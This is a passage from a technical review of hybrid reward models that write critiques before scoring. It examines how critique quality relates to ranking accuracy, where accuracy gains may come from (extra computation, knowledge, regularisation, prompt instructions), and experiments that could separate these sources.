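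The choice of critiques for training the value head could explain some of the losses. MM-RLHF trains its value head on reference critiques instead of the model's own, and this mismatch was enough to eliminate CLoud's gain at 8B. If the rebuilt version in *BaseReward* kept this feature, it would have had the same problem, with weaker reference critiques than the original. Liu and colleagues trained the critique writer in their version of CLoud on unfiltered examples. For their written-score models, they had removed example judgements that led to the wrong ranking, but they couldn't do this for CLoud because its critiques contain no scores to check.

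Hybrids also do better when tested by the people who designed them. Ankner and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all found gains of at least 3 points for their own designs. When a hybrid served as a baseline for another design, the results were +1.2, +0.1 and −9.6 or worse. Tuning is one possible reason. CLoud's best learning rate was a fifth of the plain model's at both sizes, and Liu and colleagues trained their baselines with the same settings as their own model wherever they could. Selective publication is another, since researchers rarely write a paper about a new design that loses to the standard one.

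Later experiments suggest that how the model learns to write critiques also matters. Reasoning from an untrained model barely helped in Feng and colleagues' experiment, while DeScore gained more from critiques filtered to agree with human preferences. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to the right verdict. Reasoning before answering, rather than answering at once, raised their 8B model's score from 87.5% to 91.9% on RewardBench and from 80.3% to 88.2% on RM-Bench. The model has no value head, so these results don't show that a value head would benefit as much.

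A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. Researchers could train plain and CLoud reward models from both Llama-3.1-70B and its instruction-tuned version, using the same pairs and tuning the learning rate separately for each of the four. If CLoud's gain were large only for the base model, critiques would mainly be making up for missing instruction training. Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the pairs would show how much of the gain could be achieved by adding labels instead.

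## How critique quality relates to score quality

There is fairly good evidence that reward models with better critics rank more pairs correctly on average. There is much weaker evidence that a correct score in any single case rests on a correct critique, or that training a model to score accurately also makes its critiques more accurate.

### Changing only the critic

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye et al., 2024), which appeared shortly before CLoud, is the most direct test. It compares reward models that differ in which language model wrote the critiques. An outside language model, not the reward model itself, assesses each response in a short paragraph, and a value head scores the prompt, response and critique together. Each reward model gets its training and test critiques from the same outside model, which avoids the mismatch that hurt CLoud when its value head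 was trained on teacher critiques.

The training set had only 5,000 pairs of chat responses, each labelled by one person. In 86.6% of the pairs, the annotator thought the preferred response was slightly better, so the labels were probably noisy. Ye and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss but subtracted a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin when the annotator saw a clearer winner.

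The experiments used six critics: two Llama 2 chat models, Mixtral-8x7B, Cohere's Command R and Command R+, and GPT-4 Turbo. The reward models were trained from three starting models. Two were base models, Llama-2-7B and a 35B model from Cohere. The third was Command R, which is the same 35B model after further training that included a large amount of preference data.

The table gives the mean of the four RewardBench category scores. Its critique F1 scores measure critique quality against reference critiques from GPT-4, combining precision (how much of a critique is factually right) with recall (how much of the reference the critique covers).

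| Critic | Critique F1 | Llama-2-7B base | Cohere 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.548 | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.623 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R | 0.625 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 0.642 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.644 | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

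GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most with every starting model. The paper reports average gains of 16 and 14 points for the two base models, but its category scores imply smaller gains. These are 8.3 and 11.5 points if every category counts equally, or about 12 points for each model if every test pair counts equally.

All the scores are low, partly because of the Chat category. Every model but one scored below 39% there, far worse than guessing, so the models had learned from 5,000 pairs to prefer the responses that Chat marks as worse. More training data fixed this. The results are similar without Chat, with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques adding 9.6 and 10.9 points for the base models and 1.4 for Command R.

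The exception in Chat was the Llama-2-7B reward model with critiques from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weakest critic. Its Chat accuracy rose from 20% to 57%, but Safety fell from 60% to 39% and Reasoning from 55% to 43%. The critiques must have pushed scores in the wrong direction in those two categories, because noise alone should have moved accuracy towards 50%, not below it. A weak critic isn't always harmful, since critiques from the same model slightly improved results with the 35B base model.

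Command R gained almost nothing from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and lost between 4 and 8 points with every other critic. On PandaLM, a test of 762 human-labelled prompts, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered its accuracy, from 63.4% to 51.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R's earlier preference training left less for critiques to add, which would explain a small gain but not a large loss. The loss may have occurred because Command R had learned to judge responses without critiques and 5,000 pairs were too few for it to adapt to the new format. Command R lost 3.7 points with critiques it had written itself, a setup close to a hybrid that critiques its own input.

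Among the five critics with an F1 score, the correlation between critique quality and RewardBench accuracy is 0.97 for Llama-2-7B, 0.55 for the 35B base model and 0.24 for Command R. With only five critics, these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that critique quality matters most when the reward model can't judge the response well by itself.

The critiques differ in quality on a training example that asks for uses for a paperclip. The preferred response lists holding papers, marking pages and a few other uses. Five of the six critics complain that the list is obvious or lacks detail. Only GPT-4 Turbo names better ideas, such as pressing a device's pinhole reset button or ejecting a SIM card. Specific omissions like these give a value head something to compare, while it can learn little from a complaint that would fit most lists.

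### What a critique is worth in labels

Ye and colleagues also trained the 35B model on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+. The critiques helped most with up to 50,000 pairs, and the two versions scored about the same at 200,000. The benefit lasted longer in Chat Hard, where more training data made both versions worse, but the version with critiques declined less.

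One well-known estimate is that a good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. It comes from a test in which training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave a higher score than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 40. With critiques from Command R+, the same 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18. With critiques from Command R or Llama-2-70B-Chat, they matched about 62,000, a ratio of 12.

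Each pair has two critiques, so the estimated ratio of 40 per pair is 20 per critique. The paper applies the figure to a critique in its introduction and to a pair in its conclusion. If GPT-4 Turbo's real gain was 11 or 12 points instead of 14, the equivalent number of plain pairs would be lower. More importantly, GPT-4 Turbo also had to critique every test response, whereas a model trained on 200,000 plain pairs needs no critiques after training. Using critiques therefore replaces a one-off labelling cost with a cost for every score.

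A strong critic's text might help simply because it contains the critic's own opinion. To check this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each test response from 0 to 10, both directly and after writing a critique. They counted how often the preferred response got the higher score.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ gives a score | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 |
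| Command R+ writes a critique, then a score | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 |
| 35B base reward model, no critiques | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| 35B base reward model, Command R+ critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 |

Command R+ scored only 6.7% on Reasoning without a critique because it often gave both responses the same score, and ties counted as errors. But ties can't explain its whole gap with the reward model, which scored 81.4%. Even if every error were a tie settled by a coin toss, Command R+ would reach only 53% without a critique and 68% with one. The reward model therefore learned something that Command R+'s scores don't capture. Most of its accuracy came from its own preference training, and the critiques added about 10 points.

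### Better critiques in trained hybrids

A hybrid writes its own critiques, so researchers must retrain the model to change the critic. Yu and colleagues retrained Critic-RM with parts of its data preparation removed. Removing the filter lowered accuracy, but this doesn't isolate the effect of critique quality, because the filter also removes mislabelled pairs. A cleaner test keeps the filter but skips the refinement step, in which the model summarises or ranks its critiques. This changes the critiques but not the preference pairs. Accuracy fell here too, although the paper shows the results only in a chart.

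Yu and colleagues also measured the quality of the critiques directly with CriticBench, a benchmark of answers to reasoning problems in mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic reasoning and algorithms. It gives an F1 score for judging whether answers are right and measures how many answers are correct after a model revises them using the critiques. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised the answers for all four models below.

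| Critic | Judging answers (F1) | Correct after revision | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, before training | 80.75 | 66.96 | 84.0, as a judge |
| CLoud, retrained | 81.91 | 69.56 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 88.25 | 74.33 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 87.93 | 73.87 | 90.5 |

Both versions of Critic-RM write better critiques than the retrained CLoud and also score more accurately. Of the two, the summarising version writes very slightly better critiques, but the ranking version scores 0.9 points higher on RewardBench. Both differences are too small to mean much.

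These results are consistent with the claim that better critics give better scores, but they can't explain Critic-RM's largest gain, which was in Safety, because CriticBench has no safety tasks. Critic-RM may have become much better at identifying dangerous requests in its critiques, or its value head may have learned to detect them without much help from the critiques.

In MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues examined what makes a critique useful by training one hybrid on the annotators' short notes and another on GPT-4o's expansions of them. They compared both with the version that received human critiques at test time, measuring the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly.

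| Question type | No critique | Trained on human notes | Trained on expanded notes | Human critiques at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90 | 83 | 93 | 100 |
| Long answers | 70 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Short answers | 79 | 68 | 71 | 100 |
| Safety | 69 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Video | 70 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| All 170 pairs | 75 | 79 | 85 | 93 |

The human notes raised accuracy by 4 points, less than half as much as the expanded notes. The expanded versions weren't meant to add new claims, but they were more explicit and fluent, which seems to have made them easier to imitate or easier for the value head to use. Critique quality in this setting therefore seems to include explicitness and fluency as well as truth.

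The jump to 93% with human critiques fits the warning in *BaseReward* about poor critics, but it exaggerates the benefit of a perfect critic, because the annotators who wrote the critiques had also ranked the responses. Accuracy on safety was 69% both with human critiques and with no critique, so either the critiques didn't contain the deciding reason or the value head didn't use it. Each category has so few pairs that the differences between categories are only suggestive, but the safety result shows that a human critique doesn't guarantee a correct score.

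### Correct scores after wrong critiques

The opposite can happen too, as in the CLoud paper's algebra problem about reciprocals. If x is one less than twice its reciprocal, then

x = 2/x − 1

x² + x − 2 = 0

(x + 2)(x − 1) = 0

The solutions are 1 and −2, and the preferred response gives the smaller one, −2. The rejected response correctly reaches x² = 2 − x but then uses −1 instead of 1 as the coefficient of x in the quadratic formula. This reverses the sign of both solutions, producing 2 and −1, and the response gives −1 as its answer.

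The 8B CLoud model's critique of this response contradicts itself. It first accepts both 2 and −1, then rejects 2 and calls −1 "the only valid solution". A reader who relied on the critique would accept the wrong answer. The value head still gives the wrong response the lower score.

The 70B model also scores the two responses in the right order despite flawed critiques. Its critiques describe both final answers as correct, even though the answers differ. Each critique also criticizes the response's starting equation, then gives an identical equation as the correction. The preferred response still scores 0.0193, and the rejected one 0.0046.

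The value head may have detected the algebra mistake in the response itself. It may have responded to something in the critique other than the verdict, such as the 8B model's description of the wrong solution as "a good start". The correct ranking may also have been luck, since a coin toss would rank the pair correctly half the time and the margins are tiny. Ankner and colleagues didn't select the example to make a point, but one case shows only that a correct ranking can follow a wrong critique, not that this is common.

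Average accuracy doesn't show how often a reward model gives a correct score with a flawed critique, or a wrong score with a sound one. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and writes sound critiques for 60. Such mismatches could occur on as few as 20 pairs or as many as 60, depending on how many of the sound critiques belong to correctly ranked pairs.

| | Correct when the critiques are sound | Correct when they aren't | Total correct |
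|---|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on the critiques | 57 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 80 |
| Scores ignore the critiques | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |

The two models have the same accuracy and equally good critiques, so the only way to distinguish them is to match each score with its own critiques and count the combinations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, made this kind of count for models that write their verdicts as text and have no value head. They used HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs in which human annotators explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from the human and model critiques and measured how well they matched, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. They counted a critique as sound if its score was above 0.5. On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves, this method agreed with their labels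 on 45, while asking Gemini directly whether a critique was correct agreed on 36.

Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7B model trained to reason before it judges. Gemini and Claude were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 82% and 80%. But combining these figures with the shares above gives a correct verdict with a sound critique in about 61% of cases for Gemini and about 53% for Claude.

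The same researchers found that models rarely reach the right answer through bad reasoning in mathematics, where there are few ways to do so. But a preference verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses at random is right half the time.

A critique can count as flawed here without being false. In one of the paper's examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies. The model also prefers the first, but it bases its choice on structure and wrongly considers both accurate. A critique that gave a valid reason the annotator didn't mention would also count as flawed, so the shares probably overstate how often critiques are false.

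Wrong verdicts almost never came with sound critiques, but this result is likely when soundness is judged by comparison with a human critique. The human critique argues for the preferred response, so a critique that argues for the other one will rarely match it. In a hybrid, each critique covers a single response and doesn't name a winner. Both critiques could therefore be sound while the value head still ranks the responses in the wrong order, as may have happened with the safety questions in MM-RLHF. For this reason, the percentages for written verdicts can't be applied to hybrids.

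### Does training for accurate scores improve critiques?

Reward models that write out their verdicts are usually trained with reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, the model writes several judgements, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each judgement's reward. If four judgements all reach the right verdict, each is left with 0 and provides no training signal, even if one critique found the decisive error and another only praised the formatting. In a group with mixed verdicts, training equally reinforces every critique that led to the right verdict, including those that got there by luck.

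In their method, RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct verdict gets extra when its critique matches the human one. A wrong verdict still gets nothing, whatever its critique. Few preference datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the extra reward for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the judge's critiques changed.

On seven benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 63.4% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the reward, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Also rewarding good critiques that had wrong verdicts lowered the average to 62.8%.

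The critique reward changed the critiques more noticeably than it improved accuracy. On HelpSteer3, the model trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the model with the critique reward used 4,436. The verdict-only model relied more on words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", much like CLoud's "generally helpful", while the other model more often used words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable".

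Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped to improve answers, since a larger vocabulary doesn't prove that critiques are better. RM-NLHF picked two responses to each problem, the models critiqued them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer guided only by the critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only model's. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where 68.4% and 67.0% were correct.

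Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models of the same kind with more detailed feedback. One helper model lists up to five key points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique that the judge wrote. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

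A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a multiple of the critique score, q. If that multiple is 1 and four judgements with correct verdicts have critique scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, subtracting the average reward from each leaves +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The model can learn from these differences, whereas a verdict-only reward would be the same for all four judgements and give it nothing to learn from.

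The helper models learned from 12,000 pairs with human critiques, and the judge trained on those pairs plus 48,000 more that had only preference labels. After training, the judge works without the helper models. Li and colleagues tested the method on a 12B model by removing one part at a time and measuring the model's accuracy and the quality of its critiques.

| Version | Correct verdicts with unsound critiques | Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks |
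|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.1% | 70.3% |
| No guided retries when every verdict is wrong | 19.9% | 69.3% |
| No critique feedback on pairs without human critiques | 22.1% | 67.4% |
| Key-point writer fixed during judge training | 23.0% | 66.7% |
| No reward for critiques | 25.8% | 68.2% |

Removing the critique reward hurt critique quality more than any other change and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This version still used key points to guide retries, so it had slightly more help than a model trained only on verdicts. Accuracy and critique quality mostly fall together down the table, but this version, in the last row, has the worst critiques and only the third-lowest accuracy. A model can therefore judge more accurately than another while giving worse reasons.

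Li and colleagues also retrained RM-NLHF on their own data and found almost none of its original gain in accuracy. It was 0.3 points more accurate than a verdict-only model when trained from Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points less accurate when trained from Gemma3-12B. The comparison may understate its benefit, because they used less than half as much training data as Wang and colleagues and RM-NLHF was a competitor to their own method. Still, the result suggests that rewarding critiques improves accuracy less reliably than it improves the critiques themselves.

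CriticBench gives some indirect evidence about hybrids. The retrained CLoud, which had learned both to write critiques and to score, judged answers only about 1 point better than the untrained Llama model, while Critic-RM judged them more than 7 points better. Both systems train a value head with the Bradley-Terry loss, so Critic-RM's larger improvement more likely comes from the critiques it imitates than from learning to score.

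LatentRM, the hybrid that rewards critiques for leading to the right ranking, still gets a training signal when every ranking is correct, because its reward depends on the gap between the scores. But like a verdict-only reward, this reward doesn't measure whether a critique is true. Adding a score like q would favor true critiques over false ones that influence the scores equally.

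## Where an accuracy gain could come from

A hybrid model writes its critique from the prompt and the response, plus some random sampling that has nothing to do with what people prefer. Call the prompt x, the two responses y₁ and y₂, and their critiques c₁ and c₂. Then

P(y₁ preferred | x, y₁, y₂, c₁, c₂) = P(y₁ preferred | x, y₁, y₂)

so a perfect scorer could ignore self-generated critiques and lose nothing. A real value head can still benefit from them. If a response claims that 8,051 is prime, a critique pointing out that 8,051 = 83 × 97 adds no information, because the factors follow from the number, but the value head no longer has to find them.

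A critique adds no new evidence about the pair of responses, so any accuracy gain must have another source. It could come from the extra computation involved in writing the critique. Learning to write critiques can also add knowledge to the network's weights, and the language-modelling loss can act as regularisation by keeping the model from fitting the quirks of its training data. The prompt that asks for the critique may also contain instructions that a model that only gives a score never receives.

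The equation doesn't apply to critiques from outside the reward model. The human critiques that MM-RLHF received at test time could add new information, as could those from the outside critics in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

### Extra computation

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a plain scalar reward model built on it computes its score in at most 32 sequential layers. If the model first writes a 300-token critique, each token can build on earlier ones, so the score can draw on about 9,600 sequential layers.

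Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument for value models, a related kind of model, in *Bringing Value Models Back*. Each of their value models is given a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the chance that the language model writing it will reach the right answer. These estimates help reinforcement learning credit the steps that led to success. A value model usually outputs one number after a single pass, as a plain reward model does.

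The argument compares two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can solve, and according to earlier theoretical work, single-pass transformers can solve only problems in this class. P contains every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, even if the steps must happen in sequence. For some decision tasks, computing the exact chance of success is as hard as any problem in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, as most computer scientists believe, no single-pass transformer can compute those chances exactly, and making it wider won't help. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P.

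Shan and colleagues trained single-pass models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed language model would succeed, using ten random seeds for each size. The error was about the same at every size but varied a lot between seeds. Models that reasoned in text before predicting had lower errors at every size, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. They were also better than the single-pass models at picking the most promising of several next steps.

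| Candidate steps | Random choice | Single pass | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning models had two other advantages. They were first trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, and their prompts gave the size and recent success rate of the language model they were judging. Without the GPT-5 training, the mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.056, and without the information about the judged model, it rose to 0.058. The single-pass model's error was 0.067, so neither advantage alone explains the gap. Extra computation probably accounts for a good part of it.

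The result applies only partly to hybrid reward models. Predicting how a half-finished solution will turn out depends on anticipating a particular model's next mistakes, while a reward model scores a complete response. Shan and colleagues exclude reward models for a related reason. They found that GPT-5 estimated success poorly from a prompt alone, although prompted models can judge finished responses fairly well. Their reasoning models also write a whole-number score from 0 to 10 instead of using a value head. The theory concerns the hardest cases and requires more reasoning steps as the problem grows, whereas real critiques have a length limit. Noticing that an answer is rude or off topic may need very little sequential reasoning.

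Extra computation is unlikely to be the main source of the accuracy gain, because hybrids gain most consistently in safety and Feng and colleagues' fixed thoughts added little. More steps seem to help mainly when the model has learned to use them well.

### Knowledge from the critiques

CLoud's training data give it an advantage unrelated to writing a critique before scoring. The 405B model labelled the pairs and wrote the critiques, but Ankner and colleagues gave the plain model only the labels. A label carries at most one bit, which is the choice of winning response, while two critiques of several paragraphs each can explain what the 405B model considers an error, an omission or a digression. CLoud's gains of 4.65 and 5.84 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the hybrid design and the extra supervision from the 405B model.

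But having that knowledge in the weights isn't enough. The version of CLoud with a value head trained on teacher critiques learned from the same teacher, and at 8B it still scored slightly below the plain model.

In MM-RLHF, the extra supervision came from human annotators, who scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave their reasons. They spent an average of more than eight minutes on each image question that called for a long answer. A plain model trained on the final rankings learns almost none of this detail, while the critique loss can teach the hybrid some of it. Zhang and colleagues consider wasting such feedback one of the main faults of ordinary reward models.

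Critic-RM has no outside teacher, and the human labels that filter its critiques are also available to the plain model. Its gain of 3 to 4 points is therefore better evidence than CLoud's gain that critiques can help without a stronger model's knowledge. In the same comparison, Yu and colleagues retrained Ye and colleagues' design, which relies on an outside critic, and the retrained model scored 87.3 on RewardBench, only 0.9 points above the plain model.

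### Regularisation without any critique

A text loss can improve a reward model that never writes anything. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that a new value head has random weights. Early in training, its large errors can distort the useful features that the network learned in pretraining. Their model, GRM, keeps the language-modelling head and trains both heads together:

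loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the simplest version, the text loss trains the model to give the preferred response a high probability. The weight α is 0.01 by default and 0.001 when the value head is a single linear layer. GRM uses only the value head to score a response, so it takes no more compute to run than a plain model. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

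| Starting model | Training pairs | Plain | GRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 | +5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | +3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 | +10.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | About 700,000 | 84.7 | 87.0 | +2.3 |

These gains are about as large as the hybrids' and also shrink as the preference data grow. Much of the improvement is in Reasoning, where the Llama model rose from 86.4 to 92.3 and the Mistral model with 40,000 pairs rose from 57.9 to 82.5. A hybrid's better Reasoning score is therefore weak evidence that it reasons in its critiques. Unlike Shan and colleagues' single-pass models, the plain models in the table improve with size, from 68.2 to 76.3 on the same 400,000 pairs, although Gemma and Mistral differ in more than size.

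The text loss helps most on unfamiliar data. In a Gemma model trained on 400,000 preference pairs, adding it raised accuracy by 1.1 points on held-out pairs from the same collection, but by 6.4 points, from 73.4 to 79.8, on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the preferred responses in the text loss with passages from web pages, papers and books, which contain no judgements of the responses. With 400,000 preference pairs, this version scored 79.2 on HHH-Alignment, almost level with normal GRM. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5, compared with 70.3 for the plain model and 78.7 for normal GRM. Unrelated text can provide much of the benefit, but relevant text is better when preference data are scarce.

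*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, a later paper, points to a similar cause. It attributes much of the overfitting in scalar reward models to large variations in their hidden states.

CLoud's critique loss may well have the same effect as GRM's text loss. Ankner and colleagues distinguish their work from GRM because they keep the language-modelling head to write critiques. But they also use the joint loss partly to prevent overfitting, and their plain model has no text loss. A GRM trained on CLoud's pairs would have been a fairer baseline. It might not have matched CLoud, though, since CLoud's critique loss has a weight of around 1, and GRM's accuracy on unfamiliar data was already suffering when the weight of its text loss, α, reached 0.1.

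### Instructions and cleaner pairs

The argument that critiques add no information doesn't apply to the instructions in a critique prompt, because they are an extra input. Critic-RM uses its prompts in both training and testing, including the safety prompt that nearly matches RewardBench's own rule. Choosing that prompt for the safety tests also reveals which kind of test each response comes from.

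Yu and colleagues describe the plain model's input as a single response and don't mention giving it the critique prompts. On Safety, the plain model scored 83.8, the retrained CLoud scored 89.0, and both versions of Critic-RM scored about 94. CLoud's original critique prompt contains no safety rule. If the retrained version kept that prompt, critiques without the rule account for about half of Critic-RM's gain over the plain model, and the rule may account for much of the rest. Before Yu and colleagues trained it, the Llama model scored 86.0 as a judge, so it could already recognize safe responses fairly well.

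The plain model was trained on the "same training preference pairs" as Critic-RM, but the paper doesn't specify whether that means before or after filtering. If the plain model was trained on the unfiltered pairs, some of Critic-RM's advantage could come from having fewer wrong labels. No experiment compares plain models trained on filtered and unfiltered pairs.

The format test in mathematics doesn't identify the source of the gain either. Once Yu and colleagues removed RewardBench's formatting clue, the plain model lost 3.4 points, or about 15 pairs, while the summarising version of Critic-RM slipped only from 83.7 to 83.0 and the ranking version from 82.1 to 81.7. (The paper's test-by-test results give the original scores of the two Critic-RM versions the other way round, so one table probably has its labels swapped. Both versions lose less than a point in any case.)

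Critic-RM's instruction to solve each problem first could focus the critique on the mathematics rather than the layout. But regularisation should also discourage shortcuts such as scoring by layout, even in a model that writes no critique. Running the format test on GRM would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Experiments that could separate the sources

Researchers could isolate the sources by training several versions of a reward model on the same filtered pairs, with equal tuning.

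| Version | Possible sources of a gain over the plain model |
|---|---|
| Plain model that also receives the critique prompt | Instructions |
| Plain model with an added loss on unrelated text | Regularisation |
| Model that learns to write critiques but scores without one | Knowledge and regularisation |
| The same model with neutral filler before the score | Knowledge, regularisation and limited extra computation |
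| Full hybrid | All four |

Training on critiques can also teach the model the prompt's instructions, so the last three versions should all have the critique prompt in their input. Each value head needs to be trained on the kind of input it will score. Removing the critique from a finished CLoud model would be an unfair test, because its value head was trained only on inputs that include one.

#### Critique training, but no critique at scoring

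In *Joint Reward Modeling*, a different group, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), built a model of this kind, JRM, to judge how well an edited image follows an instruction. JRM trains on 200,000 examples with both a preference loss and a loss on critiques written by GPT-5, then scores with the value head alone. The group changed only the text, keeping the images, preference labels and architecture the same, and measured accuracy on two benchmarks of image-editing preferences.

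| Text in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques, shuffled between examples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-5 without the dataset's score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-5 with the dataset's score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Critique training added 5.9 and 4.1 points on the two benchmarks, even though the finished model writes nothing. Training on plain descriptions, which don't assess the edit, produced about half of that gain. When GPT-5 wrote the critiques without seeing the dataset's score, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on each benchmark, so most of the gain didn't depend on critiques repeating a verdict GPT-5 had already seen. But GPT-5 also wrote the descriptions, which may have taught the model to recognise details in the images.

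Training on shuffled critiques badly hurt JRM, whereas training on unrelated text helped GRM. One likely reason is that JRM gives its text loss a weight of 0.7. Another is that each shuffled critique is paired with the wrong images. The network can predict such text most easily by ignoring the images, so it learns to discard information that the value head needs. GRM's unrelated passages stand alone, so they don't create this conflict.

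JRM is the closest experiment to a scalar reward model distilled from critiques, but it has no matching version that writes a critique before scoring. It shows that training on critiques can help in image editing even without writing one at scoring time, but not how much of a text hybrid's gain would remain without the critique. DeScore, a video model, would be convenient for measuring this. Critiques were sometimes hidden from its value head during training, so researchers could score the same videos with and without them.

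Liu and colleagues' version of CLoud is close to the opposite experiment. It uses separate networks for writing and scoring, so critique training can't regularise the scoring network and can pass knowledge to it only through the text of the critique. This version gained only 0.1 points overall, and its scores hardly varied between critiques. Both results would make sense if much of the usual gain comes from sharing a network, but the amount of data and the tuning also differed from Ankner and colleagues' experiment.

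#### Swapped critiques

Researchers could also exchange the critiques of two responses after training. For a preferred response y⁺ with critique c⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ with critique c⁻, this produces four scores. They divide the usual score difference exactly into two parts, leaving out the prompt to save space:

response part = ½ [r(y⁺, c⁺) − r(y⁻, c⁺) + r(y⁺, c⁻) − r(y⁻, c⁻)]

critique part = ½ [r(y⁺, c⁺) − r(y⁺, c⁻) + r(y⁻, c⁺) − r(y⁻, c⁻)]

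Suppose the preferred response scores 0.8 with its own critique and 0.6 with the rejected response's critique, while the rejected response scores 0.3 with the preferred response's critique and 0.1 with its own. When each response is scored with its own critique, the difference is 0.7, with 0.5 coming from the responses and 0.2 from the critiques. If the critiques' share were close to zero, that would suggest that any accuracy gain came from training and not from the critique text at scoring. A large share would show only that the value head relies on critiques, since it might have been just as accurate without them.

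Nobody appears to have published this test for a hybrid. JRM's shuffling took place during training. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), which trains models to correct answers, also varied the critiques during training. It used about 10,000 problems and three kinds of critique: accurate ones, specific ones from unrelated problems, and a fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. The trained models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% respectively on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the starting model already scored 85.3%, so GSM8K was too easy to reveal a difference.

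#### Filler and shared instructions

Neutral filler of the same length as a critique only partly controls for computation. It gives the network more positions at which to process the response, but the filler is fixed in advance, so all the positions can run in parallel and the longest chain of steps stays at 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. If filler didn't help, the gain could still come from sequential reasoning. A better control would be a neutral summary that the model writes itself, because each word could build on the last but the summary would contain no assessment of the response.

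Giving the plain model the critique prompt is much simpler, but neither Ankner and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report doing it. For Critic-RM, this would mean putting the safety rule before each safety example in training and testing, and using the filtered pairs. If the plain model's Safety score then rose from 83.8 to about 94, Critic-RM's largest gain would be achievable without critiques.

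## A value head compared with a written score

A model that has just written a critique can write a score in its next few tokens without a value head, so the case for a value head is separate from the case for critiques.

### What the value head adds

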